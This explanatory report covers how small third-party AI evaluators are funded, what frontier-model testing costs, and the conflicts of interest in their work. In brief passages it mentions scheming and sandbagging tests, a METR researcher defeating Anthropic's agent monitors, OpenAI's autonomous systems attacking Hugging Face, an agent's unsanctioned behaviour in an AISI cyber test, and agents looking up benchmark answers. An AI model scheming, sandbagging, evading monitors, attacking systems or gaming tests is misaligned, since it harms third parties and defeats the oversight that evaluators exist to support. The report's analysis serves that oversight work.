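# How small AI evaluators are funded, and what the funding does to their work

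## Who are the small AI evaluators?

A third-party evaluator (or evaluator) is an organisation that tests AI models, or checks claims about their safety, from outside the company that built them. The models come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators look for abilities and behaviour that could do serious harm, which may include whether a model can deceive the people who supervise it, break into a computer network, or help someone make a biological weapon. Some evaluators are charities and some are companies. They depend on developers for access to models because they cannot compel it, and often on foundations, governments or investors for money because testing rarely covers its own costs.

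The usual argument for having small AI evaluators is that a company with a product to sell should not be the main judge of whether that product is safe. The founders of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, made this argument when they launched the lab. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reason that developers have. Much of the evidence about a model's safety would help criminals or competitors if the company published it, but an outside evaluator can examine that evidence in confidence and publish its conclusions.

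### From first contact to the system card

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but testing one before its public release, known as pre-deployment evaluation, requires the developer's permission. The work therefore starts with an invitation or a request, followed by a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's procedure and includes excerpts from its agreements. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers to pay every outside evaluator, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline the payment. No payment depends on the result.

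The evaluator's staff then get access to early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Where the test calls for it, OpenAI also supplies a version with fewer safeguards, so that testers can measure abilities the model would otherwise refuse to show. Several organisations that tested GPT-5 in 2025 could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reading it can reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished product. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

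The tests vary with the risk. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, asks models practical laboratory questions in its Virology Capabilities Test. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *About Apollo* defines as an AI system covertly pursuing objectives its developers did not intend. OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* cites Apollo's scheming tests of o1, a 2024 model, and METR's tests of how well o1 could work autonomously and do AI research.

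In some engagements, the evaluator reviews the developer's tests instead of running its own. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see how far a malicious user might get. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked for a review of its methods instead. METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group, following OpenAI's guidelines on which recommendations were in scope (METR, 2025). OpenAI adopted some of the outside advice and gave its reasons for rejecting the rest. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its public account of the review.

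Most readers learn an evaluator's results from a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model describing its tests and their results. The developer writes the card and may give the outside work only a paragraph. An evaluator can publish a longer account of its own, as METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) have done, though OpenAI reviews such accounts for confidentiality and accuracy before publication.

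### From pilots to embedded evaluators

The first pilots were informal. In 2022 and early 2023, a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tried out early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. That team became METR, a separate charity, in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Over the next two years outside testing became a regular part of large launches, and government AI institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation joined in. But evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, as Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then a developer may have been using the model internally for months. Early in 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents,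 and succeeded with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Then OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, after details of the attack came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the company has not kept that promise. An embedded evaluator is one whose staff work inside a developer, with access to some of its internal systems and records. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR such access, and on 16 November OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

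### How small is small?

Evaluators have few staff, and embedding some of them in an AI company leaves fewer for other work. Apollo Research has committed six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR, probably the best known of these organisations, lists 27 technical staff and six operations staff on its website, besides its leaders and policy staff.

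Budgets are harder to establish, because only the charities have to publish accounts and those accounts appear late. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, and took in $13.6 million, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. FAR.AI, a charity that tests how well models' safeguards hold up, spent $8.6 million that year and took in $24.3 million. The FAR.AI figures are a little less certain because they come from a summary of its filing in Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*. "Small" therefore means something like a few dozen people and, on 2024 figures, spending of under $10 million a year. METR, at least, has grown since then, hiring researchers, operations and policy staff, and a chief operating officer in the spring of 2026.

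Large firms also evaluate AI systems. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. A charity with 40 employees and one line of work cannot sustain an unprofitable testing contract for long, whereas a consultancy can cover the loss with income from its other business.

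The same few people also hold or have held positions at several organizations. METR's filing for 2024 lists Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, as a director, and Curi noted that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing testing groups as too close to the developers. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to test its models.

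### Four legal forms

An evaluator's legal form determines who may keep any money left over at the end of the year and who can remove its leaders.

METR, Transluce and FAR.AI are US charities, known as 501(c)(3)s after a section of the tax code. A charity has no owners. It may run a surplus, but it must keep the money for its charitable purpose and may not distribute it to founders, directors or donors. METR took in $5.4 million more than it spent in 2024 and kept the difference as reserves. The directors answer to the tax authorities and their state's attorney general for the charity's purpose. Donors who dislike the directors' decisions can withhold their next grant, but donating gives them no vote on who sits on the board.

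New groups often begin as a project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends them its legal status. The sponsor usually receives the donations, signs the contracts, employs the staff and takes a percentage as a fee. It holds any surplus in its own accounts, earmarked for the project, and the project's leaders answer to its board. FAR.AI discloses in *We are committed to transparency* that it worked this way under the Players Philanthropy Fund for most of 2022, before incorporating that October.

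Apollo became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in January 2026, after several years under a fiscal sponsor. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Delaware law, under which many American companies incorporate, requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. This gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit. But the shareholders still elect the directors, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike the balance, so the public has no means of making them put safety first.

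Irregular is an ordinary company funded by venture capital. Its directors answer to its shareholders, and it can distribute its profits or reinvest them. Venture investors generally prefer reinvestment because they expect to make their money when the company is sold or goes public. They commonly ask for a board seat and the right to get their money back before other shareholders if the company is sold.

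A charity cannot simply give its assets to a business, so an evaluator that changes from a nonprofit to a company has to pay for the assets it takes along. When Apollo became a company, it had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted and paid the nonprofit that amount (Apollo Research, 2026).

### Where the money comes from

Developer fees are payments from a developer for an agreed piece of work. FAR.AI and METR are charities with the same tax status, but only FAR.AI accepts these fees. It says that charging for its consulting protects its charitable resources, because free work would subsidise private companies. It gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It presents this policy as a way to protect its accuracy.

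People and foundations give grants and donations because they want the work to exist, and they receive no service in return. Some grants are for general support, such as the $2,178,700 that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended for Apollo. Restricted grants pay only for the project they name. Contributions made up 99.7% of METR's income in 2024, and the rest was interest and other investment income.

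A public body buys a defined service under a government contract. METR now earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Governments can also donate, and METR thanks the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters.

In-kind support is help given as goods or services, here mostly free model use, computing credits or office space. Organisations differ on whether it counts as payment. OpenAI lists credits for its models as one form of compensation. METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers (tokens are the units of text by which developers meter and price model use) but states that it has accepted no funding from them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices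 and a place to work. Both evaluators disclose these arrangements, and free access does not personally enrich their staff. However, an evaluator that had to pay list price for the same access would need to find the money elsewhere, so one that takes no money from developers can still depend on them.

Unlike all of these, investment is not revenue. An investor buys a share of the company and expects to get back more than they put in, so the size of an investment doesn't show whether customers want to pay for the company's tests. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year in fees, spends $10 million a year and sells $18 million of new shares. Its revenue is still $4 million a year, and the $18 million will cover its annual loss of $6 million for three years. By then, it must have found more customers, cut its costs or persuaded someone to buy more shares.

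Charity accounts can also mislead because of when grants are recorded. Charities count grants as revenue, and under American accounting rules they generally record a firm multi-year pledge in full in the year the donor makes it. A charity that reports income far above its spending, as FAR.AI did for 2024, may be holding money meant for later years. For the same reason, comparing a charity's revenue with a company's is a poor way to judge which organisation is larger or healthier.

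The table shows the organizational form, subject and funding of eight evaluators. Two of them have had little mention so far. Epoch AI is a research group that mainly measures models' general capabilities, and Gray Swan is a security startup that attacks models to find out how easily they misbehave.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main risk tested | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Charity | Loss of control over autonomous AI agents | Donations and grants |
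| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Scheming | Investment, with some grants |
| Transluce | Charity | Deception, manipulation and other unwanted behaviour | Donations and grants |
| FAR.AI | Charity | Safeguards that attackers can get around | Donations and grants, with some fees |
| SecureBio | Charity | Help with biological weapons | Grants, with some fees |
| Epoch AI | Charity | General capability, not one danger | Grants, with some commissioned work |
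| Irregular | Venture-backed company | Cyberattacks | Investment and developer fees |
| Gray Swan | Private company | Attacks on models and misbehaving agents | Investment and customer fees |

An evaluator's legal form is only a rough guide to where its money comes from. FAR.AI is a charity, but some of its paying clients are AI developers. Apollo has shareholders, but philanthropy still funds part of its governance work and research. Epoch AI has partnered with OpenAI, and has worked with METR on MirrorCode, a test in which AI agents must rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code.

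## What does it cost to test a frontier model?

Whatever its legal form, an evaluator pays for model use, for people's time and for the test itself. The cost of testing one model is roughly:

cost = (runs × tokens per run × price per token) + (paid hours × hourly rates) + (fixed costs ÷ number of models tested)

Before it gets a first result, an evaluator has to pay for writing the tasks, timing skilled people on them, and setting up software and secure computers to run them. It pays these fixed costs once, so each model's share depends on how many models it can test before the test goes out of date. It pays for model use and paid hours again with every model. Model use covers the model's runs, each of which is one attempt at one task. Paid hours are the hours that researchers, outside experts and study participants spend on that particular model.

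### Running the model

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models through nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. The average run cost $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.40. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of about $800 for running one agent (a model together with the software that lets it use tools) on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

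According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and a pass through its multimodal version cost over $2,200 with the most expensive model. Anyone developing an agent or a test may need dozens of passes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. For a range called The Last Ones, AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. An attempt of that length costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Ten full-length attempts with either Claude model therefore cost about $850.

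That works out at $0.85 per million tokens, compared with an average of $16 in the leaderboard's runs. Apart from the different models, the most likely reason is a discount for repeated text. At each step an agent sends the model a record of everything it has done so far, and developers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. List prices are therefore a poor basis for a budget. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) also warns that costs estimated from a sample of runs may not match the cost of the full benchmark.

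AISI's latest and hardest range, Zero Energy, was also cheap to run. Breaking in cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its whole test cost about $2,000 in model time.

### Timing people

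To calculate a model's time horizon, METR has to know how long each task takes a skilled person. The timed attempts used to measure this are called human baselines. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 of them, totalling 2,529 hours. Most came from outside professionals with about five years' experience.

METR offers $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, in its job advert *Contractor Software Engineers*. At the basic rate, 2,529 hours would cost about $253,000. One of the paper's authors put the cost at "over $150k" in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (HCAST is the largest of METR's task sets). That figure excludes payments for writing tasks and spending on the system for collecting baselines. It may be lower than $253,000 because METR paid less for some of the earlier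 attempts, or because it counts only part of the hours.

Much of the money goes to failed attempts. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR calculates a task's length from the successful ones. If half of all attempts fail, an evaluator that wants three successful attempts at an eight-hour task needs six in total, which cost $4,800 at $100 an hour, before bonuses. The cost would be lower if some people gave up early.

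METR paid contractors bonuses for success and speed, so a contractor who was stuck could earn more by moving on to another task. Kwa and colleagues think this made the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because only the quickest people finished them.

For 21 tasks, METR had no baselines and used its researchers' estimates instead. The HCAST contributor wrote one task that nobody completed under METR's conditions, so its estimate relied on hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest but distrusts the arrangement. Still, when the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed.

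A METR author explained that the organization made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are "very expensive" to create. Error bars shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving them takes about four times as many tasks and about four times the money to write and time them.

### A budget for testing software agents

Suppose an evaluator builds a test with 170 tasks, as many as METR's, and runs a model eight times on each, as METR did, for a total of 1,360 runs. Sixty-six of METR's tasks take a person only seconds to complete, and the budget includes no money for writing them.

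| Item | Calculation | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | 1,360 runs × 2 million tokens × $5 per million | $13,600 | METR's number of runs; tokens and price are assumptions |
| Staff time | 3 people × 120 hours × $120 | $43,200 | Assumption |
| Human baselines (once) | 2,529 hours × $100 | $252,900 | METR's hours and advertised basic rate |
| Writing tasks (once) | 104 tasks × 40 hours × $100 | $416,000 | METR's number of longer tasks; hours and rate are assumptions |
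| Share of one-off costs | $668,900 ÷ 10 models | $66,890 | Ten models is an assumption |
| Total for one model | $13,600 + $43,200 + $66,890 | $123,690 | |

Model use is 11% of the total, and almost all the rest pays for people. If the test were useful for only two models, the cost per model would be about $391,000. The evaluator also needs about $726,000 before it can report on the first model, so it can't spread the payments across models as the table does.

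Staff time is a recurring cost because somebody has to check what happened in the runs. Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also discovered, after paying for the runs, that one agent's software had leaked test data to it, and they had to discard those results. In the job advert *Member of technical staff evaluation execution*, METR asks for an engineer to run its tests who can debug from logs and spot bugs in transcripts. Setting up even someone else's benchmark could take one person a week, or $4,800 at $120 an hour, before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the purpose.

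Evaluators can spend less on runs. EarlyEval predicts a run's outcome and stops it early, and AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends testing where the estimates are already precise enough. Halving the number of runs in the budget above would save less than $7,000. Spending on security is harder to cut. AISI published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a cyber test, and in October 2026 it described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work still to do.

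### Why longer tasks cost more

When an agent resends its whole record at every step, its total token use grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model has processed about 5 million tokens after 100 steps and about 20 million after 200. Discounts for repeated text reduce the cost, as does software that condenses the older parts of the record. But if every run in the budget above cost $85, as AISI's 100-million-token attempts did, the cost of model use would rise from $13,600 to $115,600, and free use from a developer would matter much more.

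Human baselines become expensive even faster. A task that takes a working week costs $4,000 per attempt at $100 an hour. If half the attempts fail, getting three successes takes six attempts, which cost $24,000 a task, or $2.4 million for a hundred tasks. More than half would probably fail, since METR's contractors already succeeded less than half the time on many of its longer tasks. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and METR accepts in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it must build new ones as models improve.

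Money may not be enough to get good human baselines for new tasks. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers have grown so used to AI that they now work more slowly without it than engineers did a few years ago. A task timed today would therefore look longer than an equally hard task timed in 2024, and a model that completed it would get too much credit. METR had a related problem in its research on developer productivity, where 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. An evaluator could estimate task lengths instead, or drop the comparison with people. Both options are cheaper, but the results would be harder to interpret.

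### When a model solves the test

If a model always passes a test, the test gives only a lower limit on the model's ability and can't measure any improvement in the next one. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. AISI then built a series of harder ranges, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

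AISI's published results don't give the cost of those five months. Assuming four people worked on the range at $200,000 a year each, including overheads, their time cost about $333,000. That is $111,000 for each of the three models AISI has tested on it so far, or roughly 55 times the cost of running GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI can still learn from the range because it plans to test other developers' models, and some of them may fail. It will probably need something harder for OpenAI's next model.

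Commercial evaluators face the same problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of the company's 22 short cyber challenges at least once. On a harder suite, FrontierCyber, success on the easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any in the hardest group. Including tasks that no current model can do is a sensible way to keep a test useful for longer, but the evaluator has to pay for those tasks well before it learns much from them.

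Tests also become less reliable when their contents leak, because a model that has seen a task and its solution in training may remember the answer. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private for this reason, so other evaluators cannot simply reuse them and share the expense.

### A budget for a biology study

An evaluator can test whether AI would help a beginner make a virus by asking a model questions or by watching beginners use it in a laboratory. Questions are much cheaper, because experts write them once and a model can answer them for a few dollars. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used the laboratory method in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus, using harmless materials. All of them could use the internet,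 and half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) of the time.

The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory. Participants attended 37 on average, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. The researchers do not report the pay rates or the total cost, so most of the figures below are guesses.

| Item | Calculation | Cost | Basis |
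|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay | 22,644 hours × $25 | $566,100 | Hours from the study; rate is an assumption |
| Completion bonuses | 128 people × $500 | $64,000 | Number with near-full attendance; amount is an assumption |
| Researchers and laboratory staff | 8 people × 9 months at $150,000 a year | $900,000 | Assumption |
| Laboratory, equipment and materials | Lump sum | $500,000 | Assumption |
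| Model use | 77 people × 1.4 million tokens × $75 per million | $8,085 | Heaviest user's total, applied to everyone; price is an assumption |
| Total | | $2,038,185 | |

The real total could easily be half or double that. Model use would be a tiny share either way, even with everyone's token use set as high as the heaviest user's, as it is in the table.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few succeeded that the trial could not reliably have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, which required about 75 people in each group. By the same method, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group. Paying 700 participants would alone cost about $2.6 million at the assumed rate.

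Most of this spending recurs, unlike METR's spending on baselines. An evaluator can compare a new model with the times people took on tasks years ago, but it needs new beginners to learn how much the new model helps beginners. It can reuse the protocol and the laboratory equipment, and perhaps the results of the internet-only group if the new participants are similar enough. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and caution that their result may not apply to newer models. Two developers had released new models before the study ended, and no small evaluator could repeat a trial like this for every release.

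Evaluators can run question-and-answer tests as fast as new models come out, but the results may exaggerate the danger. Leading models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks at the time of the trial, yet they gave its participants modest help at best. A reasonable compromise is to run the cheap question-and-answer tests on every model and save laboratory trials for the occasional model that seems to mark a real change.

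### Competing with developers for staff

METR has told potential donors that it competes directly with frontier developers for staff, and that its recruitment depends partly on fundraising because of "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. It needs people who follow frontier research closely, because developers' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how they trained them. Those people could usually work for a developer instead. Daniel Ziegler, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, had moved from METR to Anthropic by the time it came out, though the paper gives no reason for the move.

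The contractors' rate of $100 an hour gives some idea of what technical labour costs. At that rate, a 2,000-hour year comes to $200,000 before bonuses. An AI developer can also offer its staff shares, which may become very valuable, whereas a charity has none to give.

In the software budget above, a 20% rise in pay for staff, contractors and task writers would add about $22,000 to the cost of testing each model, more than the whole bill for model use.

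## What do AI developers pay their evaluators?

The amounts are mostly secret, but the forms of payment are known. The simplest is a fee for a defined test, where the developer and the evaluator agree on a question, a deadline and a price before the work starts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, according to The Information. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations in 2025 for Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

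Fees for single tests suit an evaluator poorly because most of its costs come before the first result. If the evaluator in the software budget above charged each customer the average cost of $123,690, it would not recover its one-off costs until the tenth test. A retainer, a regular payment for staying available, would also bring in money between model releases. But once an evaluator has hired staff on the strength of a retainer, losing that client will hurt it more.

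A fee also limits the evaluator to the question in the contract. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2026, wrote in a post quoted by NPR that embedded auditing will fail if auditors are "hired to do a specific job" instead of getting the access an employee has. An evaluator that notices something worrying outside its brief may have neither permission nor budget to investigate it.

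Computing credits cover only model use, so the evaluator still needs other money for staff wages. A developer that commissions a benchmark buys the test itself and may own the questions.

Developers also give grants through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund started that October with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists, mainly to pay for new evaluations and new ways of attacking models. A pooled fund makes it harder for one company to punish a critic by withholding the next grant, though all the companies that pay into it would prefer mild findings. The fund is also small, given that METR alone spent $8.2 million in 2024. In its report on third-party assessments, the Forum accepts that assessment services need "sustainable funding models" and warns that the field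 cannot reach the necessary scale without them, but it does not propose any.

### Why there are so few published prices

In a November 2025 statement, OpenAI said that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, but it gave no amounts. It said that it wants the field to be "well-funded and sustainable", and that some organisations decline payment because of their philosophy about taking it. Contract excerpts published with the statement define the terms of the agreement as confidential information, so an evaluator that signs cannot reveal its fee unless OpenAI agrees, which helps explain why evaluators don't disclose the amounts either.

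The same excerpts allow evaluators to reuse their work for research and teaching with OpenAI's approval, but not commercially. An evaluator on those terms could not resell its findings to an insurer, for example, so OpenAI's fee has to cover the full cost of the work unless a donor or investor makes up the difference.

Other developers have published less detail. In July 2024 Anthropic invited outside organisations to propose new evaluations and offered to fund those it selected, without naming a sum. Evidence of what Google DeepMind pays comes from the organisations it hires. Epoch AI gives the year and subject of its corporate work but not the price, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It publishes the amount of almost every donation of $70,000 or more. For example, it discloses that Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics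 benchmark, but not what OpenAI paid to have FrontierMath built. Epoch AI has no public price list, but it says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants.

Bug bounties are an exception, because developers have to advertise the prize to attract entrants. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would get past ChatGPT agent's safeguards on all ten questions in a biology set. Bounties are designed to pay only for finding faults, so they give testers no reason to be lenient, but a careful test that finds the safeguards sound earns nothing.

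OpenAI promises its assessors that no payment depends on the result. That rules out the crudest form of influence, but the result could still affect who gets the next contract. Suppose an evaluator earns $150,000 a year from a developer and believes that a harsh report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Publishing the report has an expected cost of $45,000, even though the developer has already paid this year's fee in full. An accountancy firm with hundreds of clients could ignore a loss like that, but an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible customers.

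### What evaluators will accept

METR has the strictest rules of the organisations that publish them, and it has tightened them. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since replaced this rule with a ban on gifts from employees, which it repeats in *Why donate?*. The ban also covers gifts made at an employee's direction, which matters because wealthy donors often give through a fund or foundation that sends the money in its own name.

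The change probably costs METR some donations, since many people who work at AI developers worry about AI safety and some of them own shares worth a great deal. But if METR relied on their donations, it would lose income when the developers' share prices fell, and a sufficiently alarming METR report might make them fall. METR can also afford to be strict, because it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's conference directory, *AI evaluation and safety research*.

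FAR.AI charges AI developers market rates where practical. *We are committed to transparency* limits FAR.AI's revenue from for-profit developers to 10% of its total annual revenue. The limit includes money from charities acting on a developer's behalf, so a company cannot avoid it by paying through its foundation. FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from its work for developers.

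Because the cap is 10% of revenue, developers' payments could equal much more than 10% of spending in a good year for grants. FAR.AI's reported 2024 revenue of $24.3 million would have allowed it to take $2.4 million from developers, which is 28% of what the charity spent that year. If its other income fell to $5 million, it could accept only about $560,000 from developers, and it might have to turn work away just when it needed the money. That is arguably when a limit should be strictest, since an organisation short of money is easier to influence. But a cap based on spending would be steadier, and a separate limit for each client would stop one developer from supplying the full 10%.

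Epoch AI sets conditions instead of a cap. Before taking on a client, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish, whether the results will be public, and whether the project will teach it something about AI. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares because it thinks they would rise when its work matters most. This gives it a financial stake in the industry it measures, though the shares are part of a diversified portfolio.

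METR refuses fees from developers and FAR.AI insists on them, and both policies have drawbacks. When METR examines a developer's model without charge, its donors pay for work that also benefits a very rich company. When FAR.AI charges a developer, it gains a customer it would rather not lose. Which policy is better depends largely on who the work is for. Donors have good reason to fund a public judgement of whether a model is dangerous, because a judgement paid for by the developer is less useful to everyone else. They have much less reason to fund a search for faults that only the developer will hear about.

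### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write them and announced the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models could solve fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. On the same day Epoch AI updated its paper, which had not previously mentioned OpenAI, to thank the company for supporting the benchmark.

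The connection attracted little attention until January 2025, when a user of the forum LessWrong pointed it out and wrote that many contributors had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI as the funder, or revealing that OpenAI had access to the data, until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it had not said which company. Besiroglu thought Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

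Epoch AI then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was holding back to check scores independently. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

A company that pays a fee for one test learns how its model did, but OpenAI owned the problems and had most of them, along with their solutions. Even if it never trained on them, it could use them to compare versions of its own models, and its competitors could not. Outsiders also could not confirm that it kept its word. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems, so this result is not evidence of cheating. But the held-back solutions were more useful to readers than OpenAI's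 assurance.

Contributors also objected that Epoch AI had not disclosed OpenAI's funding. Some mathematicians might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, or asked for more money, if they had known. The confidentiality clause caused most of this harm. If Epoch AI had named its funder in November, contributors and readers could have judged the arrangement for themselves.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It has continued to work for OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. That year it also evaluated Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, which OpenAI, one of Google DeepMind's main competitors, had paid to create.

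### Payment in OpenAI's embedded pilots

Two of the four organisations in OpenAI's embedded pilots are working without a fee. METR's rules forbid it from accepting one, and Transluce has declined payment for its pilot, which puts its staff on site for six weeks from early December 2026.

It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire. Both are businesses, and OpenAI's general offer of compensation presumably extends to them. Apollo had six people working for four months, which comes to about 4,000 hours, or $480,000 at the $120 an hour assumed in the software budget. Apollo's investors and donors are covering that cost if OpenAI isn't.

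Goodfire's work looks the most like an ordinary service. Its researchers will study how OpenAI's models work internally to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between assessors who check a developer's claims and assessors who supplement its staff with skills it lacks, and Goodfire's work is of the second kind. A fee for such work is no more troubling than any other consultancy fee, provided that nobody presents the work as an independent check. OpenAI's announcement calls all four organisations "assessors", which makes the difference between the two kinds of work harder for readers to see.

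Goodfire's ownership raises further possible conflicts of interest. Anthropic was one of the investors in an early $50 million round of venture capital, according to Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A*, so one of OpenAI's main competitors put money into a company that now works inside OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays. The prospect of such a sale could influence a company's founders far more than any testing fee. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. To be useful to readers, those disclosures would need to cover shareholdings and takeover talks as well as fees.

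### Is free model use any safer than cash?

In the appeal that described its older donation rule, METR also gave free model access as an example of its conflicting incentives. Developers provided this access for evaluations, and several also let METR use their models for research outside evaluations. If METR would otherwise have bought that use, the free access is worth as much as cash, because METR can spend the money it saves on wages.

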